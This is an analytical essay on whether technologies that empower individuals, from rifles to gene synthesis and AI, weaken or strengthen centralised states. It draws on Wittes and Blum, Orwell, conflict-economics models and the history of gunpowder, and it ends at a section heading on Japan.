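# Do technologies that empower individuals weaken or strengthen the centralised state, and what follows for security institutions?

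## What is the claim, and what does "state power" mean in it?

A technology of mass empowerment is one that is widely available and gives individuals or small groups capabilities, including destructive ones, that only states or large organisations once had. Writers on security usually have in mind hacking tools, gene synthesis (making DNA to order), cheap drones and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. They ask what happens to a state when many people, some of them outside its borders, can do what only armies could do before. One answer is that the central state weakens because it can no longer protect those who obey it. Another is that states also adopt new technologies, usually with more money and staff than their challengers, and end up stronger.

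### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase comes from Benjamin Wittes, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. In 2010 Brookings was asking scholars how future technology might strain the American constitution. In response, Wittes (2010), in *Innovation's Darker Future*, imagined a graduate student in 2025 who secretly recreates the smallpox virus, infects himself and spreads the disease before anyone suspects him. For months the authorities cannot tell whether a hostile state, a terrorist group or one man has attacked them. No such attack happened in 2025, but Wittes meant the student to illustrate a whole class of technologies with fairly definite traits.

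He contrasted biotechnology with nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb in secret laboratories and controlled the key materials, whereas biologists developed genetic engineering in the open and published their methods. The materials of biotechnology are also common and cheap, unlike enriched uranium, and the work keeps getting quicker. A team in New York took three years to synthesise the polio virus, which it reported in 2002, and a year later another group assembled a viral genome of similar length in two weeks. Nearly all uses of biotechnology, including governments' own, are civilian, and research that helps to cure a disease can often help someone to cause one. A biological attacker is also hard to identify. After a nuclear strike the suspects would be a handful of states, but investigators needed seven years to prepare a case against one man for the anthrax letters that killed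 five people in the United States in 2001, and doubts about his guilt persisted.

Wittes also compared this class of technologies with firearms. The First Congress thought guns valuable enough to protect in the constitution, and later governments thought nuclear weapons dangerous enough to keep to themselves. He argued that neither approach suits biotechnology, because it is too dangerous to leave unregulated and too widely understood for governments to keep to themselves.

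A day after the paper's date, Wittes (2010), in *Two New Brookings Papers by Lawfare Authors*, announced that he meant to write more on the theme. He did so in a book with Gabriella Blum, a Harvard professor of international humanitarian law. Wittes and Blum (2015), in *The Future of Violence*, widened the class to include networked computers and robotics, and described a coming world of "many-to-many" threats, in which anyone can attack anyone from anywhere. In *Confronting National Security Threats in the Technology Age* (Brookings, 2015), the transcript of the book's launch, Blum said that a government once had to watch about 192 other countries, but must now also watch hundreds of thousands of companies and organisations and seven billion people. She called this an extreme way of putting it, and Wittes did not claim that the world had reached that point yet.

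Her example of the trouble it causes was a hacker known as OxOmar, who in 2011 posted the credit card details of tens of thousands of Israelis. People generally believed he was a 19-year-old Saudi working from a café in Mexico. Israel, Saudi Arabia and Mexico each had some claim to jurisdiction over him, but none had a clear one under international law. Austin (2015), in a review of *The Future of Violence*, observed that the same dependence on networks that gives a teenager such reach also makes everyone else easier to hurt.

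### Weber's definition and Hobbes's bargain

Almost everyone in this debate uses the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he described it as the community that, within its own borders, successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Other people and organisations may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber defined the state by its means, physical force, and declined to define it by any purpose.

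Weber's monopoly is on legitimate force, so a licensed security guard does not break it. Neither does a man who straps explosives to a drone, provided the police can arrest him and most people think they should. The monopoly breaks when somebody else claims the right to use force and gets away with it. Destructive capability can therefore spread widely before a state stops being one in Weber's sense. William Galston, a political theorist at Brookings who spoke at the launch, added that no state has ever had a complete monopoly, because none can guarantee everyone's safety and people keep a right to defend themselves when the state fails to protect them.

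Wittes and Blum take their explanation of why people should obey the state from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, since Weber's definition doesn't include one. Hobbes saw government as a bargain. People give up some of their freedom, including most of their freedom to use force, and in return a sovereign (Hobbes's "Leviathan") protects them from one another and from foreign enemies. In *Leviathan* (1651), he held that the duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them. When they announced *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum asked what remains of the bargain if the spread of technology leaves the Leviathan "toothless".

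A state's monopoly of force and its protection of its people are separate ideas, and the case for a weakening state needs both. Many negligent governments have failed to protect their people yet kept their monopoly of force for decades. The argument that failed protection leads to a failing state depends on Hobbes being right about how people behave when protection fails, not just about what they would then be entitled to do.

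### The argument in steps

Nobody in this literature sets the argument out as a proof, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Destructive capability is spreading from states to small groups and individuals.
2. States provide security through a few central hierarchies, such as armies, national police forces and intelligence services.
3. Such hierarchies cannot stop many dispersed attackers.
4. A state's authority rests on its ability to protect.
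5. So the central state weakens, or governments must reorganise it.

The claim that capability is spreading is the best supported of these steps, but it still drew the hardest question at the Brookings launch. Ben Wizner, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, asked why, if so many people can already kill on a large scale, so few do. He pointed out that educated cultists with nerve gas killed about a dozen people on the Tokyo subway, while attackers with knives killed about three times as many at a Chinese railway station. Wittes admitted that the more one reads about what is possible, the more puzzling this becomes. He tentatively answered that very few people want mass death, that fewer still have the training for it, and that terrorists mostly copy what worked last time. Blum replied that technology adds a new kind of offender, someone who would never assault a person face to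 face but will do harm through a screen. Wittes's answer is only partly reassuring, because it depends on both malice and training being rare, and a tool that replaced training would remove one of those limits.

The view that a few hierarchies provide security was already out of date in places when Wittes and Blum wrote, and it fits armies much better than computer networks. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the oil company BP did the physical work of protecting the American coast while federal officials, as Wittes describes it, judged BP's performance. When somebody attacked Wittes's website, the attack was too small to interest the police, so he hired a private firm, Cloudflare, to fend it off.

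The word "stop" is also ambiguous. No police force has ever stopped all murders, yet citizens do not conclude that they live in anarchy. Wizner noted that American roads kill at least 30,000 people a year, that existing technology could cut the number drastically, and that the public has decided the reduction isn't worth the loss of freedom. People evidently tolerate many preventable deaths without withdrawing their allegiance from the state. The argument depends on how many they would tolerate from deliberate attackers, which nobody in the debate has measured. Fifty small attacks a year might have quite different effects from one engineered epidemic.

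Some versions of the conclusion are stronger than others. In a strong version, *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (Nautilus, 2019), Phil Torres, a writer on global catastrophic risk, argued that it is hard to see why the state system would not become obsolete. "Omniviolence" is the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for a condition in which very few people can kill very many. Torres also gave reasons to doubt this forecast, including that defensive technology might advance faster than offensive technology. In his 2010 paper, Wittes made the more modest prediction that the federal government would lose its monopoly over security *policy*. He expected companies, universities and individual scientists to do much of the work, with government mainly coordinating them. By 2015, he and Blum wanted the state to have greater surveillance powers, and concluded that Leviathan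 was still the best friend people had.

### Taylor's version

Miles Taylor made the most prominent recent version of the argument in a May 2026 interview on the podcast Hidden Forces. He had been chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security, and then head of advanced technology and security strategy at Google. According to the programme's summary of the episode, *AI and the Collapse of State Power*, he argues that the empowerment of the individual is eroding the foundations of centralised states, and considers whether less centralised forms of organisation will follow when federal institutions fail to protect people.

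Taylor makes a stronger factual claim than Wittes did. He holds that almost anyone alive today could, with time and a little money, build state-like capabilities in almost every domain, from drones to cyberattacks, and that biology will soon follow. Russia's interference in the 2016 American election took about 500 people, and he estimates that he could now run something similar alone on perhaps a thousandth of the budget. He is a former official, but he offered no test of this estimate, and running such an operation would not necessarily change how anyone votes.

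He also says that people no longer need a national broadcaster for news or a post office for messages, so central institutions matter less to them even in peacetime. But his main argument is still about protection. In his view, governments exist first of all to protect people from each other, and a government that cannot do so loses public trust and then everything else.

He sees two broad outcomes from there, which he named "feudal" and "futurist" on Hidden Forces. In the feudal one, the state no longer protects people, and warlords and militias offer protection instead, as in the early Middle Ages. In the futurist one, governments deliberately hand down powers, and states, cities or voluntary networks of citizens take over much of the provision of security. He expects the outcome to differ between countries, with more civil conflict and less war between great powers this century.

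Demetri Kofinas, who was interviewing Taylor, questioned handing powers down because the United States tried a loose confederation in the 1780s and it proved unworkable. Taylor replied that the confederation failed because its members could not match the security a large federal government provides, and that the new power of individuals has changed this. But if a small community can now defend itself with weapons that only a nation once had, its attackers can have them too, and Taylor gave no reason to think that the defenders would gain more.

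### The opposing thesis

Kofinas also made the case against his guest, although he partly shares Taylor's worry. He said that government's powers grew in every earlier technological revolution he knew of. Industrialisation set labour against capital and packed people into cities, and governments created new regulatory bodies to deal with both. The internet brought mass surveillance. Kofinas suspects that AI may break this pattern, but he supports that suspicion only with a feeling, while he supports the pattern with historical examples.

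Danger creates a demand for government. Kathryn Urban, reviewing *The Future of Violence* in American University's *Book Review*, retells one of its examples: Rome built roads for its soldiers and citizens, robbers used them too, and the empire had to institute patrols. Something similar followed the anthrax letters. Congress made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification, required laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents to register, and ordered checks on their staff. Wittes cites figures showing that the FBI had run 32,742 of these checks by 2009. One attacker had shown how much harm a single insider could do, and the federal government ended up knowing far more about biologists than before. Wittes expected the same after any larger attack, because officials would be unable to resist the pressure to act. He also recalled that the American presidency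 grew from a tiny office at the founding into a vast bureaucracy during the New Deal and the Second World War, with little change to its constitutional text.

States can also learn to use whatever their opponents use. Blum herself said that the biggest winners of the technological revolution may yet be states, and that which side gains more is an open question. In Galston's account, a new technology gives insurgents the first move and tips the balance with the government their way for a time, and then functioning states catch up and restore it. He cited Egypt, where the old order had returned four years after the uprising that people credited to Facebook, and China, where officials who once found the internet baffling had learned to control it. The legal scholar Philip Bobbitt takes a longer view. In *The Shield of Achilles*, he traces five centuries in which great wars broke one form of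 the state and produced another, and he expects the next form to be a "market state". On that reading, new technology may well end the state as we know it without making people any less governed.

The word "functioning" limits Galston's argument more than he made explicit. Blum pointed out that research groups list dozens of countries as fragile, and a government that can barely police its capital may never catch up. Galston's argument also assumes that everyone survives until the state catches up. Wittes objected that an engineered pathogen could do irreversible damage while the state was still learning. Galston replied that humanity already lives with nuclear weapons, and Wittes answered that only a handful of states hold them. Neither man could establish how long the state would take to catch up, and the time surely varies with the technology. George Orwell thought that the cost and complexity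 of the dominant weapon decided whether the state or the individual gained power.

The two theses differ most in how they expect people to react when the state fails to prevent an attack. If people conclude, with Hobbes, that they no longer owe obedience to a state that fails to protect them, they turn to militias, private guards or their own weapons. If they conclude that the state needs more money and wider powers, each failure makes it bigger. The American response to the 2001 attacks plainly followed the second pattern, and Taylor's old department is one of its products. But the United States was a rich country with a working government, and the attack came from abroad, so we can learn rather little from its response about how people react when attacks are frequent or the government is already weak.

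### Three meanings of state power

Some of this dispute is about words, because "state power" can mean at least three different things.

State power can mean *power over citizens*, or what a government can find out about the people in its territory, demand from them and forbid them to do. Taxation, surveillance and licensing are examples. This kind of power depends on state capacity, a government's practical ability to tax, administer, police and enforce its decisions.

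*Power relative to armed challengers* is the government's ability to defeat or deter a lone attacker or an armed group (an organised body outside the state that uses violence, such as a militia or a cartel). It can fall even while the government's own forces grow, if the challengers improve faster. A government that can defeat an attacker may still be unable to protect people from the attack. For example, a man with a home-made pathogen could not govern a village, and the police might well catch him, but the state could still fail to protect millions of people from him.

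*Concentration of power inside the state* is how far decisions and the means of force sit with a few people or bodies at the top. A state can be strong and decentralised, or weak and centralised. Technology could increase this concentration as easily as reduce it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, has nearly the opposite fear to Taylor's. In an interview Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she warned that AI could lead to an extreme concentration of power in a small group. One of her remedies is to make sure that several branches of government have the best AI systems.

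These distinctions clear up a puzzle that Galston found in *The Future of Violence*. Early on, Wittes and Blum write that new technologies reduce the power of states relative to their citizens, but some 250 pages later they embrace the state as the best available protector. Galston called this a split personality. The two positions fit together if the state is losing ground to challengers and Wittes and Blum want to offset the loss by giving it more power over citizens. Cameron Pringle, a US Air Force officer who reviewed the book, suggested how the state might gain that power. People may tolerate stronger police powers as they come to fear "little brother", the dangerous fellow citizen, more than Big Brother. The same technologies would then produce super-empowered states alongside super-empowered individuals.

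Taylor points to years of declining political freedom around the world, as measured by the monitoring group Freedom House, and interprets the decline as governments reasserting themselves against people who challenge their authority. He may be right about the motive, but a government that successfully represses its citizens has more power over them, so in this sense the decline is evidence against a general collapse of state power. Kofinas's list of regulators and surveillance programmes shows governments gaining power over citizens, but leaves open whether an armed group could beat the police.

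## What makes a technology favour rulers or their challengers?

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), George Orwell argued that the newspapers had missed the urgent question about the bomb, which was how hard it is to make. While the bomb was still a rumour, many people had believed that any lone lunatic in a laboratory would soon be able to blow up civilisation. Orwell thought that, had they been right, small states would have become the equals of great ones and the state would have lost much of its power over the individual. But President Truman's remarks suggested that the bomb was enormously expensive and that only three or four countries could build it, so Orwell expected it to concentrate power further.

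### Orwell's rule

Orwell argued that, as a general rule with exceptions, ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend towards despotism, while the common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic. He added that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only "so long as there is no answer to it".

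Orwell ends the essay by imagining an atomic bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock. Such a bomb, he thought, might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or it might have ended national sovereignty and the highly centralised police state. He did not choose between these outcomes, which roughly match the feudal and futurist ones Taylor described eighty years later. He also had reason to be wary of forecasts, because people had once expected the aeroplane to abolish frontiers and the radio to bring nations together, and in his view both had done the opposite.

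A technology can be cheap and simple in its price, the skill it requires or the supply of its parts, and these don't always go together. A low price also helps the state, which can buy a hundred thousand of whatever the challenger buys one of. Laboratory equipment may be cheap but useless to someone without years of practice, and Wittes was relying on this when he said that few people have the training for mass killing. Orwell credited the rifle's success partly to its being easy to smuggle and to scores of countries being able to produce it, so no single government could cut off the supply. If a weapon depends on a component that only two or three factories make, the governments that control those factories have power over everyone who uses it, however easily an amateur can assemble it.

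Economies of scale also matter. One person can use a grenade about as well as an army can, but a battleship is useful only as a whole. Orwell thought that only a method of fighting that did not depend on "huge concentrations of industrial plant" could reverse the drift towards fewer and larger powers.

The last condition is whether a counter to the weapon exists and who can afford it. Orwell gave this only a few words, but it can override the rest of his rule. If a cheap weapon has an effective counter that only governments can afford, everyone is armed but only the government is protected, and ordinary people may be weaker against the government than before anyone had the weapon.

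### Putting the rule into a formula

Orwell's rule gives no way to weigh these conditions against each other. Economists who study conflict have a tool that helps, the contest success function, which turns each side's fighting effort into its share of the prize or its chance of winning. The commonest version, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, set it out, is:

share of side 1 = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ + … + Fₙᵐ)

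Here F is a side's effort, which might be weapons, soldiers or money, and m is decisiveness, which sets how strongly an advantage in effort becomes an advantage in results. One way to understand m is to suppose that chance multiplies each side's effort by a random amount, and the side with the higher product wins. For a particular distribution of these random amounts, this gives exactly the formula above, and the larger m is, the less chance matters.

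If a state exerts 100 units of effort and a single challenger exerts 10, the challenger gets 10/110, or 9%, at m = 1. With the same efforts, it gets 24% at m = 0.5 but only 1% at m = 2, a 24-fold difference.

If a tool multiplies the challenger's effort by five and leaves the state's unchanged, the challenger's share at m = 1 rises from 9% to 33%. Once the state adopts the tool too, its effort is 500 against the challenger's 50, and the challenger's share returns to 9%. This is the simplest form of Galston's argument that functioning states catch up. The 33% shows how much the challenger can gain before they do.

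| Efforts | Challengers' share at m = 0.5 | at m = 1 | at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 100, one challenger 10 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| Only the challenger has the fivefold tool | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| Both have the tool | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| State 100, ten separate challengers of 10 | 76% | 50% | 9% |
| State 100, the same ten fighting as one | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The state can catch up fully in this case because the tool changes only the amount of effort. A technology can also change m. If it makes fights less decisive, so that m falls from 2 to 1, the challenger's share rises from 1% to 9%, and the state cannot reverse this by buying the same equipment. A technology can also favour one side at equal strength, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a version of the formula with a weight for this. If the weights favour the challenger by three to one, its share at m = 1 rises from 9% to 23% and stays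 there even if the state copies the tool exactly. Whether a technology helps challengers therefore depends both on whether states adopt it and on whether it still favours the weaker side once everyone has it.

If ten challengers have 10 units of effort each and the state has 100, the state keeps 24% at m = 0.5, 50% at m = 1 and 91% at m = 2. Fighting as separate groups helps the challengers only when m is below one, meaning that fighting is indecisive. When m is high, they do far better as a single force, which would raise their combined share at m = 2 from 9% to 50%. But a single force needs commanders, pay and discipline, which make it more like a state.

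These results depend on the form of the equation. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a form in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts, not their ratio. If the challenger starts at the same 9% under that form and both sides then multiply their effort by five, the gap grows from 90 units to 450 and the challenger's share falls to about one in a hundred thousand. A tool that everybody adopts would then favour the state. The ratio form assumes that the result between any two parties does not depend on what third parties hold, which is doubtful if challengers help one another. It also lets the state use its whole strength against everyone at once. If the state had to split its 100 units evenly between ten cities, with a challenger of 10 units in each, every fight would be even at any value of m.

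### When many armed parties can coexist

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, by the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995), asks when a world without rulers can last. Hirshleifer defined anarchy as a system in which people can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He regarded this as a kind of order because each party settles on some balance between producing things and fighting over them. The 2009 book version of the article finds the pattern in the gangs of Prohibition Chicago, in gold miners facing claim jumpers and among male elephant seals.

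Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive and decisiveness (m) is low enough for extra fighting to bring strongly diminishing returns. Otherwise it may give way to hierarchy, or to a formless condition he called "amorphy". In his model m must be below one, and an example suggests why. A party with one unit of effort against 100 gets 9% of the contested resources at m = 0.5, so even a tiny armed group gains something by fighting on. At m = 2 it gets 0.01% and may as well submit. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, added that success makes further success easier, so one party will probably dominate in the long run unless m is fairly low.

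If he is right, Taylor's feudal future of warlords and militias requires good weapons that also make fighting indecisive, and wars that leave people enough to live on.

Hirshleifer treated each contestant as a single actor. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) instead modelled groups whose members would each rather somebody else did the fighting. He found the opposite result, that a mixture of fighting and production stayed stable with decisiveness m above one, even when every member needed a high income. Free riding plausibly keeps each group from pressing its advantage as hard as a single actor would. But Hausken also found that greater decisiveness makes the balance easier to upset and reduces the number of groups that can survive. Both therefore conclude that decisive weapons leave fewer armed parties, though they disagree about whether a world of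 many such parties collapses abruptly at some threshold.

Papazyan (2024), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, modelled the same process inside a society, where families build up power, pass it on to the next generation and fight over resources. In the model, competition can keep power evenly spread in a small society, but in a large enough one power ends up with a few, because those who fall behind have less and less reason to keep trying. This suggests that a population of empowered individuals may not remain equals, although the result depends on how the model's equation counts differences between families.

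### What kind of state wins

The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica have built several models of states that compete by force over centuries. Their *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies* (2012) concludes that conflict favours the society with the most "free resources", roughly what remains of its output after it has fed its people and given them a reason to work. Subsistence farmers cannot take time off to fight without starving, so a richer neighbour can conquer them even if they outnumber it. In the model, large, rich and expansionist societies win. A technology that raises the output a state can draw on can therefore strengthen that state, even if it is not a weapon.

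*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) found that when outside powers have little influence, one state tends to dominate, with inefficiently high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. Levine and Modica's chapter in *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (2021), edited by Bisin and Federico, reports that a single power dominated China, India or Europe about 37% of the time over roughly two thousand years before the industrial revolution, with each region weighted by population. In their account, the main obstacle to dominance was interference by outsiders who were hard to invade, such as the English off the coast of Europe.

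In the model in *Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022), military technology matters when outsiders are strong. Each society has a commercial elite that pays a transfer to a military elite. A society is "extractive" if the transfer is high and the military elite has the upper hand, and "inclusive" if the transfer is low and the commercial elite has the upper hand. Good fortifications let a small garrison hold off a large army, so the defenders' effort hardly matters, and the region settles into a balance between extractive states. If attackers can break down walls, defence depends on how hard people are willing to fight. A commercial elite that pays little at home resists hard because it has a lot to lose from conquest. It also gains nothing by conquering others, since in the model it pays the same transfer either way. A balance between inclusive states can then last, and the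 paper's title refers to the apparent weakness of these states. Levine and Modica trace the rise of the West to the cannon, which made this balance possible in Europe, and to Genghis Khan, whose arrival led to a single extractive power in China.

This is in tension with Orwell's argument, because cannons were expensive and hard to make, yet in Levine and Modica's model they helped the more open societies. But the two accounts are about different contests. Orwell was mainly interested in whether people could resist their own rulers, whereas the winners in the model are still states, and the people who matter in them are elites.

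The model gave the right outcome for fourteen of the fifteen historical periods tested, five each from India, China and Europe. The exception was China under the Sui and Tang dynasties. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because outsiders and fortifications were classed simply as strong or weak, the outcomes were already known, and only two of the fifteen periods were balances between inclusive societies.

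### The power to destroy and the power to rule

The formula's "share" suits territory, which rivals can divide, and a state that loses 1% of its land has not lost much. If an attacker wants to poison a city's water supply, the 1% has to be read as a chance of success, and the chance that at least one attack succeeds grows with repeated attempts. Suppose a hundred people each try once, each with the 1% chance that the formula gives a weak challenger at m = 2. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The state will probably fail to protect the city even though it is far stronger than each attacker. The same problem affects any defence that a single successful attack can defeat.

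The successful poisoner would not govern the city afterwards. In the handbook chapter, Levine and Modica account for this difference between overthrowing a state and governing it by assuming that the most powerful societies are unstable. They call these societies zealots, who can overthrow a state through fanatical effort but cannot keep the effort up. In their earlier paper the same role belongs to "barbarian hordes", aggressive groups without durable institutions, and they give Alexander the Great as an example. When a dominant state falls in these models, the most likely sequence is that zealots overrun it quickly, a long period of warring states follows, and then a new stable power takes over.

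Their case study is the end of imperial China. The Qing dynasty survived decades of rebellion, foreign war and economic depression. Then in 1911 a series of revolts took less than a year to end institutions that dated back to about 605. Sun Yat-sen, who led the revolution, soon lost power to a warlord, and for some 35 years warlords, Nationalists, Communists and Japanese invaders fought over the country. The Communists controlled about a quarter of China in 1946, and by 1949 they had driven the Nationalists to Taiwan.

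The zealots lacked what Levine and Modica count as state power, such as stable government, taxation, conscription, efficient courts and law-abiding citizens. Weapons supply none of these. On this reasoning, cheap means of destruction could make governments fall more often and prolong the disorder between them, but centralised states would still tend to come back. The case of China alone does not establish this, and Levine and Modica chose it because its records were good. Their zealots are also groups large enough to seize and hold land for a while. The model does not cover a lone attacker who wants no land, or an attack so destructive that nobody can rebuild.

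### Why the balance can tip as both sides spend more

Scholars of international security put the question in terms of an offence–defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If the attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who spent $1 million, the balance is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that the ratio may change as both sides spend more. (This is Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford, not the Michelle Garfinkel of the survey of conflict models.)

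One of their examples is the search for "zero days", software flaws unknown to the developers and users. Attackers look for these flaws to exploit them, and defenders to repair them. In the simplest version of the model, both search at random, and the number of usable flaws an attacker has is the number it finds times the fraction the defenders have missed.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and the defenders always search ten times as hard as the attacker. If the attacker finds 1 flaw and the defenders find 10, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws, meaning flaws the defenders have missed. If both sides get a tool that makes searching five times as productive, they find 5 and 50, which leaves the attacker with 2.5. If the tool makes searching ten times as productive, the defenders find all 100 and the attacker has none. A tool that both sides adopted changed nothing in the contest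 formula, but here it helps the attacker at first and then the defenders as it becomes more productive, even though the ratio of effort stays the same.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. When armies are small relative to the front, an attacker can mass its troops at a thinly held point. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually hold every point strongly enough to stop such an attack. France had built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that if both sides had spent double, the defence would plausibly have done notably better.

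The later gain for the defence depends on whether defenders can cover every opening, and sometimes they can't. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its missile, and a ship fires two at every incoming missile, a quarter of the missiles get past on average, which is 2.5 out of 10 or 25 out of 100. When both sides spend more, more missiles hit, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe were far from certain, but thought defensive drones might manage something like a wall, since drones can hover and take on several attackers in turn.

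Software is the encouraging case for the argument about states and individuals, but the model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search and that a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it. In practice, many users are slow to install repairs. The model's "defender" is everyone with an interest in fixing the software, not a government. The defence does better than this simple model implies if both sides use similar tools and so find similar flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens and most forms of terrorism for later work, and those are the cases that worried Wittes most.

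A gain for attackers does not always make everyone worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter each other with few weapons. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and their wars are still large. A very large advantage for attack makes war likely but also shorter and less destructive. This may reassure states about each other, since they have something to lose and can be deterred, but it is of little use against an attacker who expects to die.

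### Where the effort comes from

The contest formula takes each side's effort as given, so it does not explain where the state's 100 units come from. They depend on taxes, recruits and the cooperation of people who report a neighbour making bombs. In the worked example, at m = 1, a tool that makes the challenger's effort five times as effective has the same effect as the state losing four fifths of its own effort. The state can lose that much without any new weapon if taxpayers stop paying and soldiers go home.

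A government that most people consider legitimate does not have to fight most of them, and its opponents find it harder to recruit. Hirshleifer noted that one can adjust the formula to show how truth or morality helps a side to win, but this does not explain how a government gains or loses that advantage.

The single number also leaves out organisation. An army of a given size may obey the government, stay in barracks or overthrow it, so a weapon that makes a ruler safer from his subjects may not make him safer from his generals. Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that traditional hierarchies reduce conflict among their members but move it to a higher, more organised level, between autocratic rulers.

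Tax matters most over a series of contests, because the result of one affects the effort available for the next. The basic formula covers a single contest, so it leaves out whether people respond to a successful attack by giving the state more money or by withdrawing their support.

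## Did gunpowder and the rifle weaken rulers?

Orwell supported his rule about cheap and costly weapons with history. He thought the great age of democracy and national self-determination was the age of the musket and the rifle. He credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the flintlock musket, which was fairly efficient and simple enough to make almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle that followed was more complex, but it still let Boers, Bulgarians, Ethiopians, Moroccans and even Tibetans fight for their independence. After that, he wrote, every advance in weapons had favoured the state over the individual.

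The dates fit loosely at best. In 1815, when soldiers still carried flintlocks, only a few per cent of British adults could vote. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after four years of fighting with machine guns, heavy artillery and tanks. The revolutions are weak evidence too, because the governments also had muskets. In the simplest version of the contest formula, a tool that both sides hold does not change the odds, so something else must explain why the rebels won. In America, French regiments and warships helped George Washington win the decisive siege at Yorktown in 1781. In Paris, some of the king's own soldiers joined the crowd that took the Bastille.

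Several of Orwell's riflemen also had governments behind them. The Ethiopians beat Italy in 1896 under an emperor who had imported rifles in bulk and could summon a huge army. The Boers fought as two republics, and lost. Bulgaria owed its freedom mainly to the Russian army. Rifles helped weak states resist strong ones, but that doesn't show they helped citizens resist their own rulers.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a recent online essay, retells as a standard story that gunpowder shifted the advantage to mass manpower, so that a knight in his castle could no longer reliably put down a peasant revolt. One reader objected that longbowmen, pikemen and gunners had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500 without bringing democracy. In most of Europe, stronger monarchies followed.

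### Cannon, fortresses and taxes

Historians call the main explanation for those monarchies the "military revolution". In the 1950s Michael Roberts argued that European warfare changed so much between 1560 and 1660 that it changed the states that waged it. Drilled infantry with firearms came to dominate the battlefield, armies grew, campaigns became more ambitious, and war placed a heavier burden on society. Geoffrey Parker later extended the period to 1500–1800 and put more emphasis on fortresses and competition between states.

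Cannon first mattered against castles, whose high stone walls let a baron with a small garrison defy his king for months. Clifford Rogers, in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, describes an "Artillery Revolution" in which guns reversed the defender's long-standing advantage in sieges. Italian engineers then designed low, thick walls backed with earth, with projecting bastions from which defenders could fire along every face. The new fortresses restored much of the defender's advantage, but they cost far more than castles, and an attacker needed a large army to surround one. Cannon and the new fortresses therefore both helped whoever had more money.

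Bean (1973), in *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, sought to explain why nation-states arose. He argued that cannon and massed infantry raised the smallest size at which a state could defend itself, and that rulers who could tax gained on lords who could not. A minor lord could maintain a castle but not a train of siege guns with its gunners, horses and powder.

European history broadly fits this. Gennaioli and Voth (2012), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, describe a Europe of hundreds of statelets in 1500, where central authority was weak and nobody held a monopoly of legitimate force. By 1800 a handful of powerful, centralised states remained. In their model, expensive wars build capable states, but the outcome also depends on how fragmented a country was at the start. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) traced the central revenues of twelve European states from 1500 to 1800 and found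 that they generally rose much faster than average incomes, though some states made no such gains. Poland, whose kings never extracted much tax from their nobles, ceased to exist as a state in 1795.

Armies grew too. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) quotes the historian John Lynn's comparison of two French kings. Henri IV thought he needed at most 55,000 troops for a campaign he planned in 1610, while his grandson Louis XIV needed nearly 400,000 in the 1690s. By the paper's own figures, the average great power at war had 95,000 soldiers in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth and 482,000 in the nineteenth. But the average share of the population under arms hardly changed, at 1.8%, 1.6% and 1.7%. Rulers fielded bigger armies largely because they ruled more people, much as one would expect from Bean's argument.

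According to *Gunpowder Empires* (2016), a text on a world-history teaching site, central authorities that monopolised the new artillery united large territories in the Near East, Russia and India. No western European ruler gained such a monopoly, and the new fortresses soon made the guns less effective. This may partly explain why western Europe ended up with several strong states instead of one empire.

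Gunpowder probably wasn't the only cause. English longbowmen and Swiss pikemen began to displace armoured cavalry before handguns mattered much, as Ayton and Price point out in *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective*. They also suspect that artillery transformed sieges only briefly, and that the growth of armies had the most far-reaching consequences. Scholars still dispute whether war or economic change did more to determine how many states survived and how large they were. *War Did Make States* defends the military explanation with a new measure of how concentrated Europe's territory became. But even if war was only half the explanation, Orwell's rule looks doubtful, because kings gained power for three centuries while their subjects could buy a handgun that an ordinary gunsmith could make.

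### Japan: many guns and firm rulers

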